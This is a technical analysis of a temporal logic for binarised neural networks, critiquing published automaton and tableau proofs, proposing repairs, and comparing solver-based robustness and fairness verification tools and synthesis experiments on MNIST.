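All five results follow from the fact that, once we enlarge the state set and correct slen, the printed automaton accepts a network exactly when the formula is true of that network with an identity block added at the end. In q_n, strong next fails, weak next succeeds, and every placeholder stands for the identity, as at the last position of the longer network. The automaton for "some block leaves every vector unchanged" therefore accepts every network whose blocks all have the same width, even though the two-block network has no such block.

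This also limits which errors can occur. As the previous section showed, adding an identity block cannot make a true formula false if the formula is in negation normal form and its only temporal operators are X and U. For such formulas, including those built with F, the automaton can wrongly accept but never wrongly reject. For formulas whose only temporal operators are X̄ and R, including those built with G, it can wrongly reject but never wrongly accept. Checking that some block has a property may therefore miss a fault, while checking that every block has it may give a false alarm.

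These results come from checking the printed definitions. They don't establish how Tao and colleagues' prototype tool handles the last block.

### Where the proof fails

Tao and colleagues prove Theorem 2 in an appendix. To show that φ is true of every accepted network, they claim that every formula in q_i is true at position i and argue by induction from i = n back to 0. They cover the cases for ⊤, constraints, ∧, ∨, U and R, but leave out X and X̄.

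The missing case for X fails at the last block. Suppose X ψ is in q_(n−1). Then ψ is in q_n, and by induction ψ is true at position n. The proof would then have to conclude that X ψ is true at n − 1, but that is the last position, where X ψ is false whatever ψ is.

The case for U relies on the same step and has a further problem at i = n. A state q_n may contain both F ψ and ψ, with ψ true after collapsing, so the automaton accepts it. But F ψ is false at position n, because U ranges only over positions below n and none are left.

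The converse, that the automaton accepts every network satisfying φ, fails because of weak next. To argue for it, Tao and colleagues let q_i be the set of all subformulas of φ that are true at position i. In a valid run, q_(i+1) must contain ψ whenever q_i contains X̄ ψ, and they assert that this holds for every i < n. At i = n − 1, however, X̄ ψ is true even if ψ is false at position n. For example, if ψ = ⊥, then q_(n−1) contains X̄ ⊥, but q_n cannot contain ⊥. They also assume that q_(i+1) contains the instantiated constraints γ[f_i], which requires the enlarged state set.

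Since Tao and colleagues derive Theorem 3 from Theorem 2, the tableau inherits the problem.

The worked example in the paper's appendix shows the mismatch. It uses a two-letter word and the formula X((▷a = ▷b) ∧ X(a = c)) ∨ (▷a ≤ b). The left half is false in any two-block network. Here a = 01 and b = 00, and the first block sends a to 10, which is not at most 00, so the right half is also false. The formula is therefore false under the semantics, yet the appendix describes an accepting run.

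A proof assistant such as Lean would probably have caught the omission, because it requires an induction on the structure of formulas to cover every operator. *LeanLTL* already defines strong and weak next for finite traces in Lean, so such a proof could start from it.

Automaton constructions for finite words have needed repair before. De Giacomo and Vardi's 2013 paper also introduced LDLf, a more expressive logic that can describe repeated patterns. Smith and Vardi (2025) report in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that the published automaton construction for LDLf recurses forever if a formula repeats an expression that can have length zero. They replaced the expressions with small automata, and their construction works for every formula of the modified logic.

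### Two repairs

One way to repair the automaton is to apply the final test one step earlier, while it is reading the last block. We add a new state called *end*, make it the only accepting state, and give it no outgoing transitions. A state q can move to *end* on a letter f if it meets these conditions:

- q contains neither ⊥ nor a formula that begins with X.
- For every constraint γ in q, the constraint γ[f] is true after collapsing.

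At the last position, the automaton ignores formulas that begin with X̄, since they are true there. It chooses nondeterministically which letter to treat as the last. If it moves to *end* while there are still letters to read, it gets stuck and that run fails.

On the two-block network, the automaton for X X ⊤ now reaches the state {X ⊤} before the last letter. It rejects because a state containing a formula that begins with X has no transition to *end*. For F(▷10 = 10 ∧ ▷11 = 11), the automaton also rejects, because it must either postpone the requirement again, which leaves a formula beginning with X, or test both constraints on block 1, where ▷11 = 11 fails. For X̄ X̄ ⊥, the automaton accepts because the state before the last letter contains only X̄ ⊥.

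The proof now works too, because a formula passes from q_i to q_(i+1) only if i + 1 is a position in the word, so the missing case for X holds. At the last position, the two parts of Theorem 1 together imply that γ is true exactly when γ[f_(n−1)] is true after collapsing.

The tableau needs the same change. At position n − 1, when only Modal would apply, the program runs the last-block test from the previous section and evaluates the constraints by applying the last block and collapsing them. Leaves still lie at n − 1, as in the printed rule, but the program applies the last block, which the printed rule omits.

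The other repair leaves the printed transitions and accepting states alone and changes the formula. Since the automaton in effect evaluates the formula on a network with an additional identity block, the formula can exclude that block explicitly. In the longer network, X ⊤ is true at every original position and false at the added one, while X̄ ⊥ is true only at the added one. Starting with the innermost temporal operators, the program makes these replacements:

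| Original | Replacement |
|---|---|
| X ψ | X(ψ ∧ X ⊤) |
| X̄ ψ | X̄(ψ ∨ X̄ ⊥) |
| ψ U χ | ψ U (χ ∧ X ⊤) |
| ψ R χ | ψ R (χ ∨ X̄ ⊥) |

For example, F(▷10 = 10 ∧ ▷11 = 11) becomes F(▷10 = 10 ∧ ▷11 = 11 ∧ X ⊤). The added position can no longer satisfy the conjunction inside F, because X ⊤ is false there, so the automaton correctly rejects. The program must not rewrite the X ⊤ and X̄ ⊥ it has just inserted. Each replacement adds a fixed number of symbols, so the formula grows linearly. This repair still needs the enlarged state set.

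Another option is to change the semantics so that temporal operators also range over position n. The theorem would then agree with the printed automaton, but an F formula about blocks could hold even if no real block had the property.

### Formulas without temporal operators

The mismatch doesn't affect formulas without temporal operators, because they have no operator that could refer to the additional position. For such a formula, the later states contain only its constraints. The automaton applies f_0, …, f_(n−1) to these constraints in order and collapses any remaining placeholders, which by Theorem 1 gives their values at position 0.

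For example, ▷²10 = 01 becomes ▷01 = 01 after block 0 and 01 = 01 after block 1, and the automaton accepts, which agrees with the semantics. Tao and colleagues' equations for robustness and fairness also contain no temporal operators, so the printed automaton is correct for those, provided its state set includes the instantiated constraints.

### Choosing a procedure

For a known network and a list of vectors, direct evaluation is the simplest choice. It needs no negation normal form or closed sets, and it follows the definition of BLTL line by line, so the last position causes no difficulty. Its running time is also predictable, whereas a tableau may have to try many combinations of disjuncts. Suppose a specification is a conjunction of 20 disjunctions, each with two constraints, and both constraints in the last disjunction are false. A tableau that chooses from every disjunction before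 applying a block can go through 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations before it fails. Direct evaluation computes each of the 40 constraints once. A better tableau would evaluate each constraint as soon as it was chosen, but would then do much of the same work as direct evaluation.

The tableau can be quicker than the backward pass when the first blocks determine the result. If a network has 50 blocks and block 0 changes the vector 00, the tableau for G(▷00 = 00) fails after applying block 0, while the backward pass applies all 50. A program that evaluates formulas recursively from position 0, only as needed, avoids the same extra work without a tableau.

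The automaton is mainly useful for reasoning about a formula independently of any particular network, such as deciding whether any sequence of blocks from a given signature can satisfy it. Even then, a program would normally generate states only as it reaches them, as *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) does for plain LTLf and the tableau does for BLTL. The tableau can also solve for an unknown block function, which direct evaluation cannot do because it has to apply each block to a vector.

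## Covering all inputs instead of a list

BLTL expands every quantifier into one copy of the formula for each vector in the signature, and direct evaluation computes each copy on a known vector. Checking all inputs this way therefore requires a signature that contains all of them. Alternatively, one can treat the input as a vector of unknown bits and use a solver to check whether any setting of those bits violates the specification.

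### How far listing goes

To check local robustness around a 100-bit input, a program must cover every vector within the permitted distance. The table gives the number of vectors and a rough time for running all of them through the 100-32-10 network. The times are for a processor that compares 64 pairs of bits at once and makes a billion such comparisons a second. Each vector takes 74 comparisons, two for each of the 32 neurons in block 0 and one for each of the ten labels.

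| Bits that may change | Vectors | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Under 0.01 milliseconds |
| 2 | 5,051 | 0.4 milliseconds |
| 3 | 166,751 | 12 milliseconds |
| 4 | 4,087,976 | 0.3 seconds |
| 5 | 79,375,496 | 6 seconds |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 17 days |
| All 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^15 years |

Up to about five bits, a plain loop is good enough because it can generate one conjunct at a time and discard it. An automaton or a tableau works less well because it puts all the conjuncts into one set. Beyond about five bits, the list of conjuncts is too long. For fairness on the 66-bit inputs of UCI Adult, the two quantifiers produce 2^132 copies of the formula, about 5 × 10^39.

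The usual remedy is a smaller signature, but "for all" then covers only the vectors in the sample. Suppose one in a thousand of the 4,087,976 vectors changes the label. About 90 per cent of random samples of 100, the size Tao and colleagues use, would contain none of these vectors, and the robustness formula would evaluate to true.

### From a formula to a solver query

Tao and colleagues use a solver for a different task, finding unknown blocks, and the verification engines described below check robustness and similar properties, not BLTL formulas. The combination below is derived here from the definition of BLTL, not taken from a published tool. In it, ∀x ∈ B^m ranges over all m-bit vectors, as if the signature contained all of them.

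The number of blocks, n, is fixed, so the temporal operators unroll into ordinary "and" and "or". For a formula in negation normal form, the rules at position i are these:

| Formula | If i < n − 1 | If i = n − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X ψ | ψ at i + 1 | ⊥ |
| X̄ ψ | ψ at i + 1 | ⊤ |
| ψ U χ | χ at i, or both ψ at i and ψ U χ at i + 1 | χ at i |
| ψ R χ | χ at i, and either ψ at i or ψ R χ at i + 1 | χ at i |

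The table is the same as in direct evaluation, but each entry is a Boolean formula over unknown bits instead of a truth value. If the program stores each entry once, the result has at most one entry per subformula and position.

Next, the program encodes the blocks. Each neuron becomes one counting constraint, y ↔ (ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_m ≥ θ), where y is the neuron's output bit and each ℓ_j is an input bit or its negation. A term ▷^k x at position i needs the constraints of the k blocks starting with f_i, or of all the remaining blocks if there are fewer than k. The term ▷x therefore needs f_0 at position 0 and f_1 at position 1, both applied to x.

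Finally, the program negates the specification and runs the solver to look for a solution. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, describe this step for properties of inputs and outputs. They encode the outputs that the property forbids, so any solution is a counterexample.

We can work through ∀x ∈ B². F(▷x = x) on the two-block network ("for every vector, some block leaves it unchanged"). Let u be the output of block 0 on x, and w the output of block 1 on x. The four neurons give

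u1 ↔ (x1 + x2 ≥ 2), u2 ↔ (x1 + x2 ≥ 1),

w1 ↔ (x1 + ¬x2 ≥ 2), w2 ↔ (¬x1 + x2 ≥ 2).

Unrolling F gives (u = x) ∨ (w = x), and the negation is (u ≠ x) ∧ (w ≠ x). Suppose the solver tries x1 = 0. Then u1 = 0 and u2 = x2, so u = x whatever x2 is, and the first half of the negation fails. So x1 must be 1. If x2 = 1, then u = 11 = x, and the first half fails again. If x2 = 0, then w = 10 = x, and the second half fails. No input satisfies the negation, so the specification holds for all four inputs. Trying x1 = 0 ruled out half of them without fixing x2. In a network with 100 input bits, a similar step would rule out 2^99 inputs.

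The order of the quantifier and F affects the query. F(∀x ∈ B². ▷x = x) means that some block leaves every vector unchanged. Unrolling it gives a disjunction of two universal statements, one for block 0 and one for block 1. To refute both, the solver needs a vector that block 0 changes and a vector that block 1 changes. These may differ, so the query uses a separate unknown vector for each block. The solver finds 10 for block 0 and 11 for block 1, so the specification is false.

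This method does not cover formulas that mix ∀ and ∃. For example, "the network can produce every two-bit output" is written ∀y ∃x. ▷²x = y, and a counterexample is a vector y that differs from the output on every x. A SAT solver searches for values that make a formula true and has no direct way to handle that inner "every". For these formulas, the program could still list the values of x, or use a solver for quantified Boolean formulas.

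### One free input or two

Local robustness leaves one input, x, free. The centre u is a known vector, so the program runs the network on it once and treats the label as a constant. The distance condition is a counting constraint, because x lies within distance ε of u exactly when at least m − ε of its bits agree with those of u. For a classifier with ten labels, the label changes when one of the other nine beats the original, so the check takes nine comparisons instead of the 90 needed to compute an unknown label. For the 100-32-10 network, the query has 32 constraints for neurons, nine for labels and one for distance, plus a clause requiring at least one of the other nine labels to beat the original. The query is the same size whether ε is 4 or 40, although a larger ε may make the solver much slower.

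Fairness compares two runs of the same network, on unknown inputs a and b. Statements that compare several runs are called hyperproperties. The program encodes every neuron twice, once over the bits of a and once over the bits of b, and adds the constraint that the two labels differ. The inputs can share variables for the attributes on which they must agree. If the sensitive attribute is a single bit, b is a with that bit flipped, so only one vector is unknown, but the program still needs two copies of the network.

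When the first input bit of the two-block network is sensitive, the two copies receive a = (0, t) and b = (1, t), where t is an unknown bit. The second output bit is the XOR of the two input bits, so it is t in the first copy and ¬t in the second. These differ whether t is 0 or 1, so both values are counterexamples.

A query can also join two networks on one input. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* tests a pair of MNIST classifiers that reject an image unless they agree on its label, so an attack succeeds only if both give the image the same wrong label. With each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, attacks were possible on 17.21 per cent of images, compared with 33.58 and 22.41 per cent for the networks separately. The solver took 0.003 seconds on average, between the times for the two single networks. Doubling the constraints evidently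 need not slow the search much, at least for networks trained to be easy to verify. A fairness query could behave differently because it also doubles the unknown inputs.

### Solvers that produce a proof

Anyone can confirm a solver's counterexample by running the network on it, but when the solver reports that none exists, a bug could have made it miss one. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) address this in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* with a solver that writes a proof and a separate program that checks it.

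For example, the first output bit of the two-block network, v1, is 0 for every input. To prove this, assume v1 = 1 and, as before, let u be the output of block 0.

- From the first neuron of block 1, v1 implies u1, and v1 also implies ¬u2.
- From the first neuron of block 0, u1 implies x1.
- From the second neuron of block 0, x1 implies u2.

The chain leads from v1 to both u2 and ¬u2, so v1 cannot be 1. The checker only has to confirm that each implication follows from a single neuron and that together they produce a contradiction. It does not repeat the solver's search, which may have included many failed attempts.

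To find such implications, the solver tracks how many of each neuron's statements are already true and how many are still undecided. If the true count reaches θ, the output must be 1. If the two counts add up to less than θ, the output must be 0. The solver also works backwards from a neuron's output. If the output is 1 and the counts add up to exactly θ, every undecided statement must be true.

Yang and colleagues' proof checker has a machine-checked proof of correctness that extends down to its machine code. During development, running benchmarks through the checker exposed a bug in the new solver. When a neuron's output was false, the solver reversed the neuron's constraint without updating the list of bits it was watching, and so drew wrong conclusions. Yang and colleagues say the bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

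The tools were tested on 960 robustness questions about BNNs of various sizes. In 125 cases the network was robust, so a proof was needed. Each tool had 500 seconds.

| Solver and how it represents neurons | Solved | Solved and proof checked |
|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL, ordinary clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat, inequalities over bits | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN, one counting constraint per neuron | 125 | 124 |

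RoundingSat was nearly as successful at finding answers, but its checker could verify only about half of them in time.

The other 835 questions had counterexamples. When almost nine in ten networks fail a test, an engineer learns little from knowing that a counterexample exists, and the number of counterexamples is more useful. Yang and colleagues estimate this number by adding random XOR constraints to the query, each of which removes about half of the counterexamples. If s counterexamples remain after k constraints, the estimate is s · 2^k. With their settings, the estimate has at least an 80 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. Their tools produced and checked such estimates for 827 of the 960 questions, while the version that translates neurons into clauses did so for 41.

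The solver's input format accepts ordinary clauses and XORs alongside the neurons, so it could express an unrolled BLTL formula without changes to the solver. But the proof only covers what happens after the solver receives the formula. If the program that generates the formula computed a threshold incorrectly or used X where it needed X̄, the checker would certify a result for the wrong formula. Keeping each neuron as one constraint at least makes the formula easier to inspect than one with millions of clauses.

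### Earlier engines

The 2020 paper *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* introduced the idea of giving a SAT solver the counting constraints directly. Its solver, MiniSatCS, uses the same two kinds of inference but produces no proofs. It took up to 309 seconds to answer each of the 960 questions, compared with up to 75 seconds for the 2025 solver.

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* reports that verifying a binarised network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers took 0.016 seconds per MNIST image, including the time to build the query, when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. An exact verifier for real-valued networks took 5.47 seconds on the same architecture. The binarised network was provably robust on 89.29 per cent of the images and the real-valued one on 94.33 per cent.

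Those times depend heavily on training. The developers removed many weights and added a penalty that kept the neurons' counting bounds low, so the solver could often settle a neuron's output after fixing only a few bits. For a larger MNIST network, the strongest penalty cut the mean bound from 148.3 to 2.7 and the mean solving time, under a one-hour limit, from 2,443 seconds to 0.005. Test accuracy fell from 98.88 to 96.26 per cent. On CIFAR-10 it fell much further, from 53.91 to 35.17 per cent. An engineer who can't retrain a finished network should expect times closer to the slow end.

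Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends SAT solving to formulas that contain arithmetic. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) added the sign function to Marabou, an SMT solver for neural networks. Marabou treats the linear and batch normalisation layers as equations over real numbers. For each sign layer, it estimates the range of each neuron's sum. If the range lies on one side of zero, the neuron's output is fixed. Otherwise the solver may have to split the query into two cases, one for each sign.

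They tested an MNIST network with 784 inputs and six blocks of 50 or 10 neurons. Marabou solved 458 of 500 robustness queries within 5,000 seconds each, using eight processor cores. They call the network strictly binarised, but they left out the first block's sign layer to improve accuracy. That block therefore does not compute a Boolean function and could not be a letter of a BLTL word.

Real arithmetic also lets Marabou handle networks that are only partly binary. On one such network, trained to classify pictures of clothing, it solved 203 of 300 queries. It took 9 seconds on average to prove robustness and 1,318 to find a counterexample. Amir and colleagues accept only conjunctions of linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, so an engineer checking a BLTL specification would have to split an unrolled F into several queries and make the outputs of inner blocks visible to the solver.

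Lazarus and Kochenderfer instead use mixed-integer programming, which looks for numbers, some of them whole, that satisfy linear inequalities. Each sign needs one extra variable that is 0 or 1. Their MNIST queries took about 0.2 seconds on average, and they report a tenfold speed-up over ordinary networks. But their average times, timeout rates and verified accuracies for the ordinary network exactly match figures that *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* quotes from an earlier study of convolutional networks. The comparison is therefore probably not between two versions of one network on one machine.

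In a second test, on an aircraft collision-avoidance controller, they report a twentyfold speed-up. That figure compares checking a binary network that violated the property, which took 2.37 seconds, with checking an ordinary network that satisfied it, which took 41.44 seconds. A solver can stop at the first counterexample, so it is fairer to compare the ordinary network with the binary network with 8-bit inputs, which also satisfied the property. Checking that one took 5.73 seconds, about a seventh of the time for the ordinary network.

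### Decision diagrams

Zhang and colleagues use a binary decision diagram to represent the set of all inputs that receive a given label. The diagram is a graph in which each node tests one input bit and has one edge for 0 and one for 1. Every path tests bits in the same fixed order and ends in "yes" or "no". Paths that need the same remaining tests share the nodes for those tests.

Counting constraints suit this format because, at each bit, the diagram only has to track how many statements have been true so far. A diagram for "at least θ of these m statements are true" needs at most θ(m − θ + 1) + 2 nodes. For 100 bits and a threshold of 50, that is 2,552 nodes, compared with 2^100 rows in the truth table. But a block combines many such diagrams, and the result can be very large.

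To limit this growth, Zhang and colleagues pass the permitted inputs through the network and keep only the vectors that each block can receive. In a 100-50-20-10 network with two bits allowed to change, building the diagrams took less than a second with this step, but without it the program had not finished after eight hours. A BLTL checker could use the step only for terms that start at position 0, because at later positions a formula can supply a block with vectors that the previous block never returns.

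Once the diagrams are built, violations can be counted exactly and quickly. For a 100-100-10 network and 30 MNIST images, an average of 996,677 of the 4,087,976 inputs within distance 4, almost a quarter, received a different label from the original image. The exact counts also provided a test of an earlier tool that only estimates them. All 294 of its estimates were within 20 per cent of the exact count, well within its guaranteed error bound.

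Whether diagrams are faster than listing depends on the network. The next table compares the average times that Zhang and colleagues measured using 39 parallel workers with estimates for a simple loop on one processor core. The estimates use the same method as those at the start of this section.

| Network | Distance | Inputs | Decision diagrams | Simple loop (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10 | 4 | 4.1 × 10^6 | 64 seconds | 1 second |
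| 100-100-10 | 5 | 7.9 × 10^7 | 734 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 784-50-50-50-50-10 | 4 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 38 seconds | 3.5 hours |
| 784-50-50-50-50-10 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^12 | 272 seconds | 23 days |

On 100-bit inputs, the loop would probably do better than the diagrams at both distances. With 784 input bits, there are too many neighbours to list, and the diagrams are far better. They can handle the deeper network because its layers are narrow. On a 784-100-10 network, which has fewer blocks but twice as many neurons in its first block, the program ran out of time or memory for eight of ten images at distance 5.

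With no restriction on the input, the limit on network size is much lower. Zhang and colleagues took 111 seconds to build diagrams with 153 million nodes for a 36-15-10-10 network, and could not finish a 64-10-10 network in eight hours. For BLTL, decision diagrams have the advantage over a SAT solver of a built-in operation for ∃. On small networks, they could check formulas that mix ∀ and ∃, such as "the network can produce every two-bit output".

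### Automata that read inputs and outputs

Automata can also cover all inputs if their words represent something other than blocks. Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* that an automaton can capture a neural network's input-output behaviour exactly. They use a special kind of weak Büchi automaton, which reads infinite words, and apply it to adversarial robustness and to finding the smallest set of input features sufficient for a decision.

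In BLTL, the automaton represents a formula and each word represents a network, whereas in Sälzer and colleagues' approach the automaton represents one network and its words encode that network's inputs and outputs. A question about all inputs becomes a question about all the words the automaton accepts, so answering it requires no signature. But this kind of automaton cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function through different blocks, such as the two-block network and a single block that computes the composition of f_0 and f_1.

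## Building networks to a specification, and what the experiments found

Tao and colleagues designed their tableau for synthesis, the search for a network that satisfies a given specification. At the start, neither the blocks nor their number is known. The tool first searches for a set of input-output pairs for each block. It then trains the blocks separately to reproduce those pairs, and finally trains the whole network on ordinary data.

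### Searching with unknown blocks

The search uses the same tableau rules as the check on a known network. But the Modal rule, which moves to the next position, cannot compute a value such as f_0(10), because f_0 is now a block variable. It leaves the expression unevaluated, and a solver later checks whether any functions fit all the expressions collected along a path.

The search goes depth first:

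1. Apply every rule except Or and Modal until nothing changes.
2. For each disjunction, choose the left-hand formula and save the node, so that the search can return to it.
3. Apply Modal, which introduces a new block variable.
4. When only Modal applies and no formula begins with X, pass the constraints to the solver. If it finds a solution, stop.
5. If it finds none, or the path has reached a depth limit, return to the most recent saved disjunction and choose the right-hand formula. If no saved disjunction remains, report failure.

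The specification (▷10 = 01) ∧ F(▷10 = 10) requires block 0 to map 10 to 01 and some block to leave 10 unchanged.

| Position | Choice for F | Constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Satisfy it here | f_0(10) = 01 and f_0(10) = 10 | Impossible, so go back |
| 0 | Postpone it | f_0(10) = 01 | Move to position 1 |
| 1 | Satisfy it here | f_0(10) = 01 and f_1(10) = 10 | Solved |

The result is a two-block network with one known input-output pair per block. The two-block network from earlier sections matches both, but so do 4,095 other pairs of two-bit functions, because the specification doesn't restrict what either block does with the other three inputs.

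Tao and colleagues do not explain what the solver does with placeholders that remain when the search stops. In the table, one more block variable, f_1, fills the last placeholder. If the tool instead reduced ▷10 = 10 to 10 = 10, as the check printed in their paper does at the end of a word, it would never introduce f_1. It would return a one-block network that maps 10 to 01, which violates the specification because no block leaves 10 unchanged.

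### How deep the search must go

The search could postpone F forever, so it needs a depth limit. Tao and colleagues' Theorem 4 gives the limit as

2^((k+1)c+p) + 1,

where c is the number of atomic constraints in the formula, k is the largest number of placeholders in any term of those constraints, and p is the number of temporal operators. For F(▷²10 = 01), c = 1, k = 2 and p = 1, so the limit is 2^4 + 1 = 17.

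The argument works by counting the different nodes a path can contain. A constraint with k placeholders can appear in k + 1 forms, depending on how many blocks the search has already applied to it. A node can contain any subset of these forms, which gives 2^((k+1)c) possibilities for c constraints. Each of the p temporal operators contributes at most one formula that begins with X or X̄, which multiplies the count by up to 2^p. A path with more than 2^((k+1)c + p) nodes must therefore contain two that match once the block variables are renamed. Tao and colleagues treat matching nodes as interchangeable, so searching deeper gains nothing.

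But matching nodes are not always interchangeable, and the limit is too low for some formulas. Let a be the vector of m zeros, d the vector of m ones, and g the fixed function that adds 1 to a vector read as a binary number (and returns a for d). The following specification forces the network to count:

(▷a = a) ∧ G(X̄ ⊥ ∨ (▷d = a ∧ ▷²d = g(▷a))) ∧ F(▷a = d).

The middle part applies to every block except the last. Each of those blocks must send d to a, so ▷²d is the next block's output on a. The constraint ▷²d = g(▷a) requires that output to be one more than the current block's output on a. Block 0 therefore returns 0 on a, block 1 returns 1, and so on, until some block returns d, which is 2^m − 1. With m = 2, the blocks return 00, 01, 10 and 11 on the vector 00, so the network needs four blocks. In general it needs at least 2^m blocks.

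The formula has four constraints, at most two placeholders in a term, and three temporal operators. The theorem's limit is therefore 2^15 + 1 = 32,769 for every m. With m = 16, the shortest suitable network has 65,536 blocks, so the search would stop about halfway and wrongly report that no network exists. Nodes at different depths match here after renaming, but earlier constraints have fixed f_5(a) as 5 and f_6(a) as 6. A correct limit must account for the width of the vectors.

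This error does not affect the experiments, because their specifications involve no such counting. The limit would be too large to be of much practical use in them anyway. A robustness specification with 100 different equations on a two-block network has c = 100, k = 2 and p = 0, which gives a limit of 2^300 + 1. In their main experiments, Tao and colleagues start from an existing network and use its number of blocks as the limit.

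### From vectors to integers

The solver works in integer difference logic, where each basic condition compares the difference between two integers with a constant, as in x − y ≤ c. A list of such conditions joined by "and" is easy to check. For example, x − y ≤ −1 and y − x ≤ 0 cannot both hold, because adding them gives 0 ≤ −1. An algorithm finds such contradictions by treating the conditions as edges of a graph and looking for a cycle whose constants add up to a negative number.

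To use this logic, Tao and colleagues read each binary vector as a number, so that 10 becomes 2 and 01 becomes 1. They introduce an integer variable v_t for each term t that arises during the search, and translate the problem with four rules:

- A constraint t_1 ~ t_2 becomes v_(t_1) ~ v_(t_2).
- If a block f returns m bits, then 0 ≤ v_(f(t)) ≤ 2^m.
- If two inputs to the same block are equal, its outputs must be equal: v_(t_1) = v_(t_2) → v_(f(t_1)) = v_(f(t_2)).
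- For a fixed function g, v_(g(t)) must be the number that g gives for v_t.

The upper limit in the range rule should be 2^m − 1. Two-bit vectors represent the numbers 0 to 3, but the printed rule also allows 4. The specification ▷10 > 11 is impossible for two-bit vectors, yet the solver could satisfy it by setting the output to 4.

The rule for constraints is correct for equality but not for ≤, because it compares vectors as integers, while BLTL compares them bit by bit. For example, 01 ≤ 10 is false in BLTL, although 1 ≤ 2. If a specification requires ▷11 ≤ 10 and also rules out the outputs 00 and 10, no vector satisfies it, since only 00 and 10 are at most 10 in every bit. The solver would still return 1, which represents 01. The error grows with vector width. For ten-bit vectors, 59,049 ordered pairs satisfy ≤ bit by bit, but 524,800 satisfy it as integers.

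Negated comparisons can cause the opposite error. The constraint 01 ≰ 10 is true for vectors but false for integers, so the solver can miss a network that exists. An engineer can avoid both errors by comparing the vectors one bit at a time. The robustness and fairness specifications in the experiments use only equality, so the difference between the two orderings does not affect them.

The rule for fixed functions is not a difference condition, so a program can express it in this logic only by listing the values of g case by case. This is possible for narrow vectors but not for an unknown 66-bit vector. The rule for equal inputs also makes the problem harder, because an implication can be satisfied in more than one way and the cycle test alone is no longer enough. A fairness specification with 1,000 pairs can send 2,000 vectors into block 1, and comparing every two of them takes 1,999,000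 implications.

The solver could satisfy the specification ▷²10 = ▷²11 by setting all four unknown values to 0, so that f_0 sends both 10 and 11 to 00 and f_1 sends 00 to 00. The equation then holds because the blocks erase the difference between the two inputs. Robustness and fairness equations only require certain outputs to be equal, so a network that gives every input the same label satisfies all of them. The network's ability to classify therefore has to come from training.

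### Training the blocks

Tao and colleagues then train each block on its own list of pairs. Internal blocks train for 150 epochs (passes through the training examples) to minimise the mean squared difference between actual and required outputs. Output blocks train for 30 epochs with cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification.

A block may be unable to learn its list of pairs, because the solver treats a block variable as an arbitrary function, while a real block consists of neurons that count how many inputs agree with their weights. For example, the specification ∀x ∈ B². ▷x = x, with all four vectors in the signature, has an obvious integer solution, but no two-bit block with weights of −1 and +1 computes the identity. Training can therefore reproduce the pairs only approximately.

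The assembled network must also classify real data. Tao and colleagues consider writing every labelled example into the specification, but conclude that the formula would be too complicated for synthesis. They could synthesise first and then retrain on the data, but they warn that retraining may distort the synthesised network. Repeating a cycle of synthesis, training and verification might correct this, though they note that the cycle is not guaranteed to converge.

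They settle on a procedure they call "enhancement". They take a trained network, keep the number and widths of its blocks, synthesise new pairs for the blocks, train the blocks on those pairs, and retrain the network on the original dataset. The procedure omits the cycle's verification step.

### Robustness on MNIST

The robustness experiment used three networks trained on MNIST digits reduced to 100 bits. R1 has the architecture 100-32-10, R2 has 100-50-10, and R3 has 100-50-32-10. Tao and colleagues chose 30 training images and maximum distances of one, two, three and four changed bits. This gave 360 cases, one for each combination of network, image and distance.

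For each case, they sampled 100 vectors within the distance, wrote one equation per vector requiring the same output as for the original image, and synthesised a separate network. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of 100 sampled vectors whose predicted label differed from that of the original image. The table gives the average rates in per cent, before and after synthesis.

| Network | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 | Mean |
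|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 42.3 → 25.0 | 47.3 → 33.7 | 48.9 → 22.0 | 51.4 → 26.7 | 47.5 → 26.9 |
| R2 | 44.4 → 36.4 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 44.8 → 34.4 | 41.5 → 33.9 | 44.8 → 34.9 |
| R3 | 40.1 → 30.9 | 41.8 → 40.8 | 43.3 → 31.7 | 44.2 → 37.4 | 42.4 → 35.2 |

The rate fell in all twelve comparisons, by between 1.0 and 26.9 percentage points. Tao and colleagues report average decreases of 43.45, 22.12 and 16.95 per cent relative to the original rates.

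| Network | Relative decrease (%) | Decrease in percentage points | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 43.45 | 20.6 | 82.62 | 81.33 | 1.29 |
| R2 | 22.12 | 9.9 | 84.28 | 81.72 | 2.56 |
| R3 | 16.95 | 7.2 | 83.50 | 78.75 | 4.75 |

The network with three blocks gained the least robustness and lost the most accuracy. Depth may be the reason, since retraining can disturb more blocks in a deeper network, but one network is too little evidence to tell.

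After synthesis, between 22 and 41 per cent of the sampled vectors still changed the label. At distances 2 to 4, some of these vectors may have been missing from the specification, which listed only 100 of thousands or millions of neighbours. Missing vectors can hardly explain the changes at distance 1, where an image has exactly 100 neighbours. If the 100 samples were all different, the specification covered every neighbour, and a network that satisfied it would have had an attack success rate of zero. The actual rates at distance 1 were 25.0, 36.4 and 30.9 per cent.

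Even if the sampling allowed repeats, it would have missed only about 37 of the 100 neighbours on average. R2's rate of 36.4 per cent would then be consistent with its specifications only if nearly every missed neighbour changed the label, but fewer than half of all neighbours did so in the original network. Many of the final networks therefore almost certainly violate their own specifications. Tao and colleagues do not report how many pairs survived each stage, so the results don't show whether the blocks failed to learn their pairs or lost them during retraining.

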